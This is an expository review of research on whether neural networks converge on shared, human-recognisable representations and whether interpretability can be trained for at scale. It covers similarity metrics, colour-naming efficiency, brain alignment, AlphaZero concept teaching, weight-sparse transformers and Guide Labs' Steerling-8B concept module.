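The fifth entry in one network's representation usually doesn't correspond to the fifth entry in another's, and the representations may have different lengths. Researchers therefore compare how networks arrange the same inputs. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) compares each input's nearest neighbours. Suppose one network places "cheese", "brie" and "beurre" closest to "fromage", and another places "cheese", "brie" and "pain" closest. They share two of the three neighbours, so "fromage" scores 0.67. The average over all inputs is the networks' alignment, which runs from 0 to 1.

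Huh and colleagues compared 78 image models and found that those that did well on more tasks arranged photographs more similarly to one another than the weak models did. They then compared language models with image models by giving the language models captions from Wikipedia and the image models the matching pictures. The better a language model compressed ordinary text, measured in bits per byte, the more it agreed with the image models. This is some evidence for a link between premise 1 and step (b), although the agreement was far from complete, with a highest score of about 0.16.

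"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" proposes that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of the world. The name refers to Plato's idea that an ideal reality lies behind what people perceive. One reason it gives is that every additional task rules out some representations, so fewer remain for a network that can do many tasks. Another is that larger networks can express more functions, so two large networks are more likely than two small ones to be able to express the best solution.

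Other experiments use model stitching, which connects the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a simple learned map. If the combined network still works, the later layers can use the first network's representation. Huh and colleagues describe successful stitches between image models trained on different sets of photographs, and between an image model and a language model. They also cite Dravid and colleagues, who found individual neurons in several image models that respond to the same visual patterns.

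### Local and global agreement

Two maps of Europe could give every town the same nearest neighbours and still disagree about the distance from Spain to Poland. Neighbour overlap would not detect the disagreement, but centred kernel alignment (CKA), another common measure, might. For *n* inputs, each network produces an *n* × *n* table *K* of the similarities between every pair of inputs, adjusted so that the average is zero. The score is

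CKA = ⟨*K*_A, *K*_B⟩ / (‖*K*_A‖ ‖*K*_B‖),

where the top line multiplies matching entries of the two tables and adds the products, and the bottom line divides by the overall sizes of the tables. The score is 1 if one table is a multiple of the other.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that CKA can rise with a network's size even when two representations have nothing in common. If both consist of independent random numbers, their CKA is roughly *m*/(*n* + *m*), where *n* is the number of inputs and *m* is the width. With 1,000 inputs, that gives 0.09 for a width of 100, 0.5 for a width of 1,000 and 0.8 for a width of 4,000. Real activations have more structure than random numbers, so the effect on them may be smaller. Width affects neighbour overlap much less. Two unrelated networks share about 1% of their ten nearest neighbours among 1,000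 inputs, whatever their width.

Depth can also inflate the scores. Researchers rarely know in advance which layers to compare, so they often try every pair and report the highest score. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs, but a 40-layer network and an 80-layer network have 3,200. If the scores were independent and followed a bell curve, the highest of 144 would typically be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, and the highest of 3,200 would be about 3.6 above it.

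To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs of one network, so that each picture was paired with a random caption, and recalculated the scores. They repeated this many times to set a threshold *c* that unrelated representations rarely exceed. They then replaced each real score *s* with (*s* − *c*)/(1 − *c*), or with zero if *s* was below *c*. When the real score was the highest over all pairs of layers, they also took the highest score from each shuffle.

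The trend towards greater global similarity largely disappeared. Networks still shared more neighbours than chance would explain, but the distances to those neighbours did not match. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker, "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge only on which inputs are close to each other.

*From Plato to Aristotle*, an October 2026 reply by Shi, Han and colleagues, disputes part of this result. It shows that the calibration itself can remove the global trend, because the threshold for the highest score rises with the number of dimensions a network effectively uses. Suppose a small network scores 0.70 with a threshold of 0.50, and a larger one scores 0.75 with a threshold of 0.65. Calibration turns 0.70 into 0.40 and 0.75 into 0.29, so a rise becomes a fall. The threshold comes from the pair of layers that scores highest by chance, which may not be the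 pair with the real similarity. For LLaMA-1, a family of language models from Meta, calibration changed the trend with size from 0.68 to −0.85. When the researchers compared fixed layers, in the middle or at the end of each network, the trend kept its original direction after calibration. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

*From Plato to Aristotle* also examines a finding by Koepke and colleagues that neighbour overlap falls sharply when researchers use many more inputs. Among 1,000 photographs, the ten nearest to a photograph of a labrador may be other dogs. Among a million, the ten nearest may all be labradors on grass, and two networks that both group dogs together may differ on which ten those are. In some of the paper's comparisons, overlap stayed nearly constant when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the number of inputs. At least part of the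 fall therefore occurs because comparing the same number of neighbours among more inputs tests finer distinctions.

Agreement about neighbours is the best-supported form of convergence, but step (b) requires a stronger form. A perfect score on either measure would show that two networks treat the same things as similar, but not that they use the same directions for the same features, because rotating a representation changes neither measure.

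### Networks that have learned nothing

Similarity between trained networks is also hard to interpret without knowing how similar they were before training. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 14 language models on 800 questions about mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions, then repeated the comparison using the same architectures with random weights.

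| Measure | Untrained networks | Trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.864 | 0.612 |
| Share of five nearest neighbours in common | 0.592 | 0.435 |

The CKA figures are uncalibrated, and with only 800 inputs, the networks' width may inflate them a lot. By the formula above, independent random numbers of width 3,000 would score 0.79. But the neighbour scores point in the same direction, and chance would produce a neighbour score of only about 0.006. Untrained networks probably agree because even random weights tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs, so every network places questions with the same format and many of the same words close together.

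This result means that a high score between two trained networks is poor evidence that they have learned the same concepts, unless it is well above the score for untrained networks. Huh and colleagues' claim that better networks are more alike than worse ones could still be true, because training could drive networks apart at first and bring them closer as they improve.

Usama and Chang also found that the trained models were more alike on questions that most of them got wrong (CKA 0.897) than on questions that most got right (0.830). The difference was clear for science and misconceptions but negligible for common sense. Mathematics showed the reverse, with 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones. They suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work in similar ways. They proposed this explanation after seeing the result, and it still needs its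 own test. If it is right, step (b) should hold best in subjects where few methods work.

### What the shared part might be

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, suggest why networks might agree on neighbours but disagree on distances. They assume that every network learns roughly the same attributes for an object but gives them different directions and strengths. Suppose a lion is a mammal and a cat, a tiger is a mammal, a cat and striped, and a goldfish is a fish. If a network gives each attribute its own perpendicular direction and a strength of 1, the squared distance from lion to tiger is 1 and from lion to goldfish is 3. Another network that gives "fish" a strength of 3 would put the goldfish at a squared distance of 11, but the tiger would still be the lion's nearest neighbour.

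They tested this idea by training sparse autoencoders on several models and comparing the sparse codes. The codes often agreed across models better than the original representations did. This agreement is closer to what step (b) claims than agreement on neighbours is, but it is still indirect evidence, because Korznikov and colleagues found that dictionaries of nearly random directions can do almost as well as ordinary ones on several tests.

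Bangachev and colleagues also compared language models with models built to represent the meaning of text, and found that the models agreed more about common English words than about rare ones. The pattern was consistent with random error inversely proportional to the square root of a word's frequency, so a word that appears a hundredth as often would have ten times as much error. If the same is true of concepts, networks will agree least about rare ones, and a label or tool developed on one network will be least reliable for those concepts when applied to another.

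Even perfect agreement between networks would not settle what they represent. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, illustrate this with a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If an internal state responds to dogs and also to horses in poor light, the correlation alone does not determine whether the state means "dog" or "dog, or horse in poor light", and two networks could share a state with this same ambiguity. Landau and Keren argue that to determine the state's meaning, one must also know how the rest of the system uses it.

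Agreement between networks does not show that they share concepts with people, so step (c) needs evidence about people. If every classifier of chest X-rays learned to recognise the typeface that one hospital prints on its films, the classifiers would share a feature that no radiologist uses. Networks also often have similar architectures and training data, and Usama and Chang cite experiments by Li and colleagues in which overlap in data and tasks made models more alike.

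### Colour words as efficient codes

Human concepts may themselves be efficient codes, which is one reason to expect a good compressor to learn them. The best-known evidence comes from colour. People can distinguish far more colours than their languages have common words for, so every colour vocabulary balances simplicity against precision.

Two colour vocabularies can be equally simple even though one is more informative. For example, two languages might each have two words for eight equally common hues arranged in a circle. One language uses a word for each half of the circle, and the other uses its two words for alternate hues. A word carries one bit in both languages. But in the first, a listener who guesses a central hue in the half that was named is wrong by one step on average, while a listener in the second is wrong by at least two steps on average.

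In 2018 Noga Zaslavsky and colleagues applied this reasoning to the colour vocabularies of more than 100 languages, using a method from information theory called the information bottleneck. It looks for vocabularies that minimise

*I*(colour meant; word) − β *I*(word; colour understood),

where *I* is the number of bits that one thing reveals about the other. The first term measures how complex the vocabulary is, the second how accurately it informs the listener, and β sets how much accuracy is worth. The languages came close to the theoretical limit. Zaslavsky and colleagues later extended the approach to names for animals.

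In 2025, Nathaniel Imel and Zaslavsky tested how language models name colours. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash used an efficient vocabulary much like that of English speakers, while Meta's Llama 3.3 70B used a simpler one that was still efficient. The models could have learned this from their training text, so the researchers also gave them invented vocabularies with random meanings. A model learned a vocabulary from a few examples and used it to name other colours, and its answers became the examples for the next round. Over repeated rounds, the vocabularies became more efficient and more like those of real languages, as happens when people do the same task.

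This supports step (c), but efficient codes can still differ from one another. A language with three colour words can convey at most 1.6 bits per word, and one with eleven can convey 3.5. Each can be efficient, but at a different value of β. The best vocabulary also depends on which colours look alike, and Zaslavsky and colleagues measured that similarity in a space based on human vision. A learner with different senses could have equally efficient categories that people would find strange. The tests of language models examined only the words they produced, not their internal representations.

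### Birds, penguins and the cost of a category

Shani and colleagues compared the internal representations of more than 40 language models, with between 300 million and 72 billion weights, with data from classic psychology experiments of the 1970s. The data cover 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture and birds, and include people's ratings of how typical each item is of its category.

To find a model's categories, the study grouped the items by how close together the model placed them, using as many groups as people had categories. It scored the match with adjusted mutual information, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groups. Every model did better than chance. The average score was about 0.45 for the first layer's representation of single words and about 0.55 in the best later layers. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million weights, scored 0.60, which matched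 or beat models a hundred times its size. Even Word2Vec and GloVe, two simple methods from the 2010s that give each word a fixed list of numbers, did about as well as many recent models.

The models matched people's judgments less well within a category. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. Shani and colleagues measured how close each model placed words like "robin" and "penguin" to "bird", and correlated the results with people's typicality ratings. Most correlations were below 0.2, although BERT reached 0.38. They were even weaker in the layers that separated the categories best.

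These correlations may be low partly because distances between representations depend on more than typicality. A representation of "penguin" also has to encode that the word is a noun, that it is fairly rare and that it names a publisher, and all of this affects its distance from "bird". A probe trained to find typicality might recover more of it. The result shows that typicality is not the main influence on these distances, but the models may still represent it.

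Shani and colleagues also claim that the models compress more efficiently than people, but the design of their comparison favours the models. Their score adds the information that a set of categories carries about the items to the average squared distance between each item and the centre of its category. They measure those distances in the model's own representation, and they form the model's categories with *k*-means, an algorithm that searches for groups with small squared distances in that same representation.

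Suppose, for example, that a model represents four animals as points on a line, with robin at 0, sparrow at 1, penguin at 5 and salmon at 6. *K*-means with two groups would put the penguin with the salmon, whereas people put it with the birds.

| Distances taken from | Score for people's categories | Score for the model's categories |
|---|---|---|
| The model (0, 1, 5, 6) | 4.3 | 1.3 |
| People (0, 1, 2, 10) | 1.3 | 9.1 |

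Lower scores are better. In the second row, the positions represent how similar the animals might seem to a person, and the result is reversed. People's categories look inefficient in the first row only because the model's distances don't match theirs. So the first row doesn't conflict with the work on colour, which measured efficiency by human perception. The measurements of category boundaries and typicality don't have this problem, because they compare the models directly with people's answers.

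### Brains and judgements as models improve

Olah's curve predicts that as networks become more capable, their concepts will first become more human and then turn alien. Testing this requires measuring how similar networks of widely varying ability are to people. Most of the evidence comes from brain scans.

*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 studies that used functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. In most of them, a person read or listened to a text, and a language model processed the same text. Researchers then fitted a linear map from the model's activations to the brain activity and tested how well it predicted new scans.

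Several studies found that larger models predict brain activity better. Antonello and colleagues found that the improvement was roughly logarithmic, so each doubling in size added about the same amount. But a wider model also provides more inputs to the linear map that predicts the brain activity. When Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones of the same width and architecture, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. Gröger and colleagues found the same kind of problem in comparisons between networks.

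Other evidence suggests that models' similarity to people levels off early in training. Hosseini and colleagues found that models trained on 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear, predicted brain activity almost as well as models trained on billions. Further training made the models better at predicting text but no better at predicting brain activity. Shani and colleagues saw a similar pattern in OLMo-7B. The agreement between its categories and people's reached 80% of its final level in the first tenth of training and rose slowly after that.

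Size also seems to matter little for judgements of similarity. In 2023 Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues compared image models' representations with people's choices of the odd one out of three objects. A model's size had almost no effect on how well the two matched, while its training data and objective had a much larger effect.

None of these results shows the late decline that Olah expected. But most of the models were small open ones, well below expert human ability in the subjects tested, so they could not have reached the part of the curve where he expected it. The results are clearer evidence against a steady rise. If better compression kept making concepts more human, the larger and longer-trained models, which predict better, should have had concepts closer to people's than they did.

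### How much of a representation maps to words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) measures, mainly in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, how much of a capable model's activity corresponds to concepts that people have words for.

Their method finds a direction in each layer for every token in the model's vocabulary. They calculate how a small change to a layer's activations would affect the final layer, at the same position in the text and at later ones, and average this effect over 1,000 texts. The resulting matrix converts any change in that layer into its average effect on the words the model might produce. A token's direction shows which activations make the model more likely to produce that token now or later, so a model can be active along the direction for "spider" without being about to write "spider".

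Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a test in which a model had to complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The direction for "spider" became active partway through the layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced it with the direction for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8.

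They then expressed each representation as a sum of a few word directions, typically about 25 in the middle layers. Together, these directions never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations, after allowing for what the same number of random directions would explain. The researchers also took the representation of a single concept, measured just before the model answered a request such as "Tell me about spiders", and subtracted the average for other concepts. Typically, only 6% to 7% of what remained lay along word directions.

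That small part had a large effect on what the model could report. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and could change its answer by swapping in the representation of a different item. Swapping only the part along word directions put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping only the rest did so in 5%, even at the same strength. When the researchers removed the strongest word directions from enough layers, the model also lost nearly all its ability to answer questions that required several unspoken steps, but it could still classify texts and find facts in a passage.

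People may be able to recognise more than a tenth of the model's concepts. The method covers only concepts that fit in one token, so it mostly misses phrases such as "conflict of interest". Much of the remaining activity seems to be grammar and bookkeeping, such as the part of speech of the current word, which people can recognise even if they rarely think about it. Variance also measures the size of a signal, not how many concepts it contains or how much they matter.

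A more basic limitation for step (c) is that every direction the method finds already has a word attached, so an alien concept could appear only as a mixture of familiar words or as part of the unexplained remainder. The measurements show that recognisable concepts are important in a capable model, but not how many unrecognisable ones it also uses.

### Learning a concept from a stronger player

A feature is also recognisable if people can learn the concept, even if nobody had it before. Chess is a good test of this, because programs have played better than any human for decades. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2025), Lisa Schut and colleagues tried to extract concepts from AlphaZero and teach them to grandmasters.

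AlphaZero searches ahead before it moves, so the researchers could compare the line of play it preferred with a worse one it had considered. They looked for a direction in the network's activations that separated the positions in the two lines. Each direction was an unnamed candidate concept, perhaps a plan or a kind of advantage.

They then filtered the candidates. To check that a concept was teachable, they trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, and tested whether it then chose the stronger version's moves more often in other positions where the concept applied. To check that a concept was new, they compared AlphaZero's games with games between human experts, and kept the concepts that AlphaZero's games captured better.

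In the final experiment, four grandmasters solved chess puzzles built around the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to puzzles of the same kind, and then solved new ones. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often after studying its solutions. They learned from examples without a definition of any concept, so they may have absorbed a new idea without being able to describe it.

The experiment is the most direct evidence that people can learn concepts from a system that outperforms them. But it had only four players, and all of them saw the solutions, so there was no comparison group to show how much practice alone would have helped. A more important limitation is that the researchers discarded candidate concepts that a weaker network could not learn, so the players' success is little evidence of what share of AlphaZero's concepts a person could learn. The players were also among the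 best in the world. Olah predicted that the concepts of very strong models would take more and more effort to internalise, and a concept that only a grandmaster can learn would fit that prediction.

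## Whether readability can be trained for as models grow

Nearly every network described so far was trained to make accurate predictions or winning moves, with no reward for being readable. AlphaZero, for example, wasn't trained to use concepts that chess players could follow. If networks become harder to read only because their training doesn't reward readability, a different kind of training might prevent it.

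### Single units in ordinary image classifiers

Scale might make a network more readable even without training for readability. A larger network has more units, so more features could have their own unit, and the network could rely less on superposition. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023). They compared nine image classifiers, from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. GoogLeNet is another name for InceptionV1, the last classifier in Olah's comparison.

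The researchers picked 84 units at random from each classifier. For each unit, a participant saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new photographs activated it more. Thirty people judged each unit. Someone who guessed would be right half the time.

When the examples were photographs, people chose correctly about 80% of the time for every classifier. If they always either understood a unit or guessed, they understood it about 60% of the time. Most differences between classifiers were not statistically significant, although the newest designs scored slightly below GoogLeNet. Training on 400 million images instead of 1 million made no clear difference to the average score, and classifiers whose decisions were more like people's weren't easier to read.

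Even 80% overstates how well people understood the units, because the two test photographs were the ones that activated the unit most and least in all of ImageNet. When the researchers chose slightly less extreme photographs for two of the classifiers, scores fell sharply, and almost to chance when the examples were computer-generated images. People who have seen a unit's strongest examples may therefore know little about how it usually behaves.

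The test also assumes that features line up with single units. If a network rotated its features, as in the "fromage" layer, people would do badly on the test even though a probe could decode every feature. So the result is evidence against the idea that scale alone makes units readable, but it doesn't show that the information in larger classifiers is harder to decode.

Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units in this way would cost about $25,000, so the researchers released their data to help others automate the test. An automated version, published in 2024, covered more than 70 million units in 835 vision models and found that units tended to be less interpretable in more accurate models. But a 2026 study by Dravid and colleagues found that groups of neurons that recur across models become more selective as the models grow. Both findings could be right, because the recurring neurons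 may be only a small share of a model's units.

### The price of single meanings

Making a layer readable can mean losing features or adding neurons. Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons and the data contain 10,000 features, with the nth most common feature appearing 1/n as often as the most common one. If every neuron must have a single meaning, the layer can store only the 1,000 most common features. These account for 76% of all feature occurrences, and the network misses the other 24%. Halving that loss takes about 3,200 neurons, and ten times as many weights between two such layers.

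A network that packs its features can avoid part of this penalty when the features are sparse enough. Designers who want efficient models may even encourage packing, as Liu and colleagues suggest. Adding neurons may never remove the incentive to pack, because a network can keep improving its predictions slightly by drawing ever finer distinctions.

Training for readability won't necessarily hurt performance, though. Training doesn't always find the best use of a network's capacity, as we saw with the trained skull network, and a constraint that favours clean, separate parts could lead to a better solution.

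In 2022 researchers at Anthropic tried to discourage superposition in language models by changing how neurons respond. Their function, the softmax linear unit or SoLU, multiplies each neuron's value by a fraction between 0 and 1, which is larger the more that value exceeds the others. In a layer with four neurons, for example, a feature that uses only one neuron might produce the values (4, 0, 0, 0), which the function turns into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0). A feature spread evenly across all four might produce (2, 2, 2, 2), which has the same length as (4, 0, 0, 0), but the function turns it into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), about a quarter as long as the first result.

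This made it much easier to study the features that lined up with neurons. But the researchers suspected that many other features, also essential to the models' predictions, did not line up and had become harder to study than in an ordinary model. To protect performance, the researchers rescaled each layer's output after applying the function, which could amplify the patterns the function had shrunk. Anyone who looked only at the clear neurons might wrongly conclude they understood the whole layer.

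### Networks with few connections

SoLU acts on a layer's activations, while another approach restricts the layer's connections. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (OpenAI, 2025) describes transformers whose weights are mostly zero, because the training procedure sets all but the largest weights in each grid to zero after every step. A neuron with ten nonzero incoming weights can take input from at most ten entries of a representation, so it can make little use of a feature spread thinly over a thousand entries. Training therefore favors concentrating each feature in a few entries.

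To measure readability, the researchers chose a set of simple tasks and, for each one, removed as much of the network as they could while preserving its performance. The part that remains is the circuit for that task, and its size is its number of connections. Averaged over the tasks, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a similar loss on the training data. The two models predicted about equally well, so the smaller circuits weren't merely a sign of a weaker model. When the researchers deleted only a task's circuit, performance on that task collapsed, so the network had no good substitute for it elsewhere.

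Making a network readable by setting weights to zero requires a larger model and more computation. At a given size, setting more weights to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Larger sparse models offered a better trade-off, but the researchers had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, roughly the size of Pythia-70M. The method has shown that a network can be much easier to read than one would expect from its training loss, but only at a scale far below that of commercial models.

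Finding small circuits for a few tasks also doesn't produce a short explanation of the whole model. Even if each of 10 million nonzero weights could be explained in one line, the full explanation would be 10 million lines long. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines whether weights can be explained individually. In a dense network, the same weight may do something different in each of many circuits. The paper finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, unlike the weights of dense models.

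It also notes that zeros are trivial to explain, so a large share of all the weights has an explanation. The share of nonzero weights explained is more informative, because in a network where 99% of the weights are zero, an investigator could explain 99% of all the weights without learning anything about what the network does.

Sparse models might still help researchers read dense ones. The OpenAI researchers trained a sparse model together with an existing dense model, using linear maps to convert each model's representations into the other's. An input could then pass through some layers of one model and some of the other and produce a good prediction. This resembles Elhage and colleagues' idea that a crowded network simulates a larger, sparser one, except that here the researchers built the sparser network and could inspect it.

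### A built-in list of concepts

A designer can also leave most of a network unchanged and make only its last stage readable. The company Guide Labs did this with Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion weights described in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*.

To build a list of concepts, the company first used a language model to tag 44 million short passages, then grouped and filtered the resulting tags, about 14 million different ones, into 33,732 concepts. These range from broad topics to fine details and style, such as a formal tone. Another model then labelled the whole training corpus of more than a trillion tokens. In a pilot study, people saw words typical of a concept and rated how well several names fitted them, without knowing where the names came from. The company's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by other people averaged 3.50, and the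 names of similar concepts averaged 2.72.

Steerling-8B's transformer layers produce a representation *h* for each position in the text. A concept module then splits it into three parts,

*h* = *k* + *u* + *ε*,

where *k* is a weighted sum of directions for the labelled concepts and *u* is a weighted sum of directions for 101,196 further concepts that the model discovers in training. The residual, *ε*, is whatever is left over. (Here *k* is a vector, not the number of active features.) The model's score for each possible token is a linear function of *h*, so it splits exactly into the same three parts. For example, the token "brie" might have a score of 5, with 3 from labelled concepts such as French food, 1.5 from discovered concepts and 0.5 from the residual. After its later training, the model uses at most 32 labelled and 128 discovered concepts at each position, so a person can inspect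 them all.

Training rewards the model for predicting text and for matching the concept labels. It also pushes the discovered concepts to capture what the labelled ones miss, without repeating them. Unlike a sparse autoencoder's directions, the concepts are part of the network itself, and the labels exist before training starts.

The directions still have to overlap, because there are far more concepts than dimensions, although the company describes the design as sidestepping superposition. The network learns its directions and decoder together, so researchers don't have to find the directions afterwards, and the problem of choosing between rival dictionaries doesn't arise in the same form.

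In a smaller trial, the company also tried removing the residual, so that every prediction had to go through the list of concepts. The model lost so much ability that the company kept the residual. Even a list of about 135,000 concepts therefore left out something useful, at least with this training method.

### Four measures of the concept module

To see how readability changes with scale, the company trained models with and without the module. Some were standard models that predict the next token, and others were diffusion models, which learn to fill in blanked-out tokens and can work on several positions at once. The main experiments with the module used between 10¹⁹ and 3 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, a 31-fold range. Steerling-8B, a diffusion model, used about 250 times as much as the largest of these. For models with the module, the company's claim to cover three orders of magnitude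 of computing power therefore depends on this one model.

All four of the company's measures improved with computing power in both designs:

- *Concept loss* is the error in predicting which labelled concepts a passage contains.
- *Independence loss* measures how much the labelled and discovered parts overlap statistically.
- *Concept contribution* is the share of the output scores that comes from the two concept parts and not from the residual.
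- *Concept alignment* is a language model's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well the tokens that a concept's direction promotes match its name.

The company fitted curves to the smaller models and used those curves to predict the values for Steerling-8B. One set of curves used only total computing power, and the other used the number of weights and the amount of training data as separate inputs.

| Measure | Better if | Predicted from computing power | Predicted from weights and data | Steerling-8B | After instruction training |
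|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | lower | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 | 2.86 |
| Concept contribution | higher | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Concept alignment | higher | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

Independence loss was lower than the prediction from computing power but more than twice as high as the prediction from weights and data, even though the curves based on weights and data fitted the small models better. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026), a shorter account for a general audience, says that independence loss was better than predicted, which is true only of the prediction from computing power. Instruction training, which teaches a model to answer requests, then raised the loss above both predictions.

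In the smaller models, Guide Labs found that concept loss and independence loss depended mainly on the number of weights, while alignment depended mainly on the amount of data. Steerling-8B's training was less orderly. Alignment rose to nearly 4 in the first third of the run and then slipped to 3.73, and independence loss rose sharply in the final third. The company blames that rise on training schedules that blanked out too much of the text and relied increasingly on the model's own concept predictions. Further training with different settings reversed part of the damage.

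### What the measures can hide

The independence loss may fall with width for a reason unrelated to readability. It is the squared covariance between each entry of the labelled part and each entry of the discovered part, averaged over all *m*² pairs, where *m* is the width. Suppose the discovered part were an exact copy of the labelled part, and the entries varied independently and by the same amount. Only the *m* matching pairs would be correlated, so with a large sample the loss would be about 12 times lower at a width of 3,840 than at 320, the largest and smallest widths in the experiments, even though the copy was exact at both. Real activations have more structure, so the effect may be smaller, but comparisons between widths still need a correction, as they do for CKA.

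Concept contribution has a different weakness, which is that it adds the sizes of the parts and ignores their signs. If the labelled concepts add 5 to a token's score, the discovered concepts subtract 5 and the residual adds 1, concept contribution is 91%, even though the concepts cancel out and the final score equals the residual's contribution. The measure also counts discovered concepts, which have no label when training begins. A high value shows that predictions go through the module, but a person might recognise only some of the concepts used.

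A concept loss of 0.002 shows little about how often the module finds the concepts that are present, because nearly all of the 33,732 concepts are absent from any given passage. If a typical passage contained ten of them, a model that gave every concept the same probability, about 1 in 3,400, would have a loss of 0.0027. The trend is still informative, because larger models detected concepts more accurately than small ones.

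Alignment is the closest of the four to what this dispute means by recognisable, and perhaps the most encouraging, since no part of the training directly rewards it. But it tests only the words that a concept promotes, and a direction can encode more than its label suggests. The company gives the example of a variable labelled "sports" that also encodes gender. The variable's contribution to a prediction would be calculated correctly, but the reader would not know that gender may be part of it.

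CycleGAN, an image-conversion network, learned to hide details of the original picture in the converted version so that it could reconstruct the original later. Early in Steerling-8B's training, the module's predictions are often replaced with the correct labels to prevent similar leaks. The finished model uses only its own predictions for concept values, so leaks remain possible.

The scaling results are also limited as evidence about crowding, because the number of concepts was the same at every model size. The module had about 420 concepts per dimension in the narrowest model and 35 in the widest, and Guide Labs itself suggests that larger models may separate concepts better because they have more room. This is the easy case for the reply, since premise 2 is about models that learn more features as they grow. A fairer test would expand the list of concepts along with the model, and the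 company hopes to reach millions of concepts.

### Capability and control

Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven standard benchmarks. Six open models of similar size averaged 57.8%, ranging from 48.2% for LLaMA2 7B to 67.3% for OLMo 2 7B. Steerling-8B was about 11% below that average in relative terms, although the other models used 2 to 16 times as much computation. The gap was larger after instruction training, when Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks and five comparable models averaged 45.4%.

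These comparisons don't isolate the effect of making a model readable, because the models also differ in their data and design. Steerling-8B, for example, saw little mathematics or code in its main training run. The smaller models are better evidence because they were trained in pairs, with and without the module. In the next-token design, the loss fell by about 15% for each tenfold increase in computing power with the module and by 13% without it. But the module makes up 89% of the smallest model's weights and only about 4% of Steerling-8B's, so it holds small models back more than large ones, and the faster improvement doesn't show that models with the module would eventually overtake those without it. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that such a module must hurt performance more and more as models grow.

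If the module's concepts drive the model's output, strengthening one of them should change what the model writes. After the main training run, this worked only in part. When the researchers added a concept's direction to the model's layers, the text expressed the concept more strongly than when they asked for it in the prompt, with an average score of 1.07 out of 2 compared with 0.91. But writing quality was lower, at 0.97 compared with 1.59, and about a third of the concepts never became active in the module at any strength the researchers tried. The model had not been trained with such changes. Later training that included them raised the scores to 1.25 for the concept and 1.06 for quality. A model with readable directions doesn't automatically respond well when they are strengthened, so the company had to train for that separately.

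### The layers beneath the interface

The four measures concern an interface that the company trained into the model. The ordinary transformer layers beneath it may be as crowded as those of any other model. The module can show that the concept of French food raised the score of "brie", but not how the earlier layers computed that concept from the text. It would also miss a concept that a middle layer uses for one step of reasoning and later layers discard, as could happen with "spider" in the question about legs.

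The company acknowledges this. It defines an inherently interpretable model as one that can faithfully answer certain questions about its outputs, and doesn't claim people can understand every part of the network. If the labels are accurate, an exact list of contributing concepts might be enough to explain why a loan was refused, but not to rule out a hidden behaviour in the layers below.

Guide Labs also has a commercial interest in the result, since it offers Steerling-8B through its own product, and the figures come from its own evaluations. It has released the model, so outsiders can test it. They could ask people, as well as another language model, to predict when a concept will be active in unfamiliar texts. They could also apply Bereska and colleagues' measure to the middle layers of two models trained on the same data, one with the concept module and one without. If the layers were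 less crowded in the model with the module, training for a readable output would have changed how the network represents things internally. Equal crowding would mean that the module makes the output readable without making the network's internal representations any easier to read.
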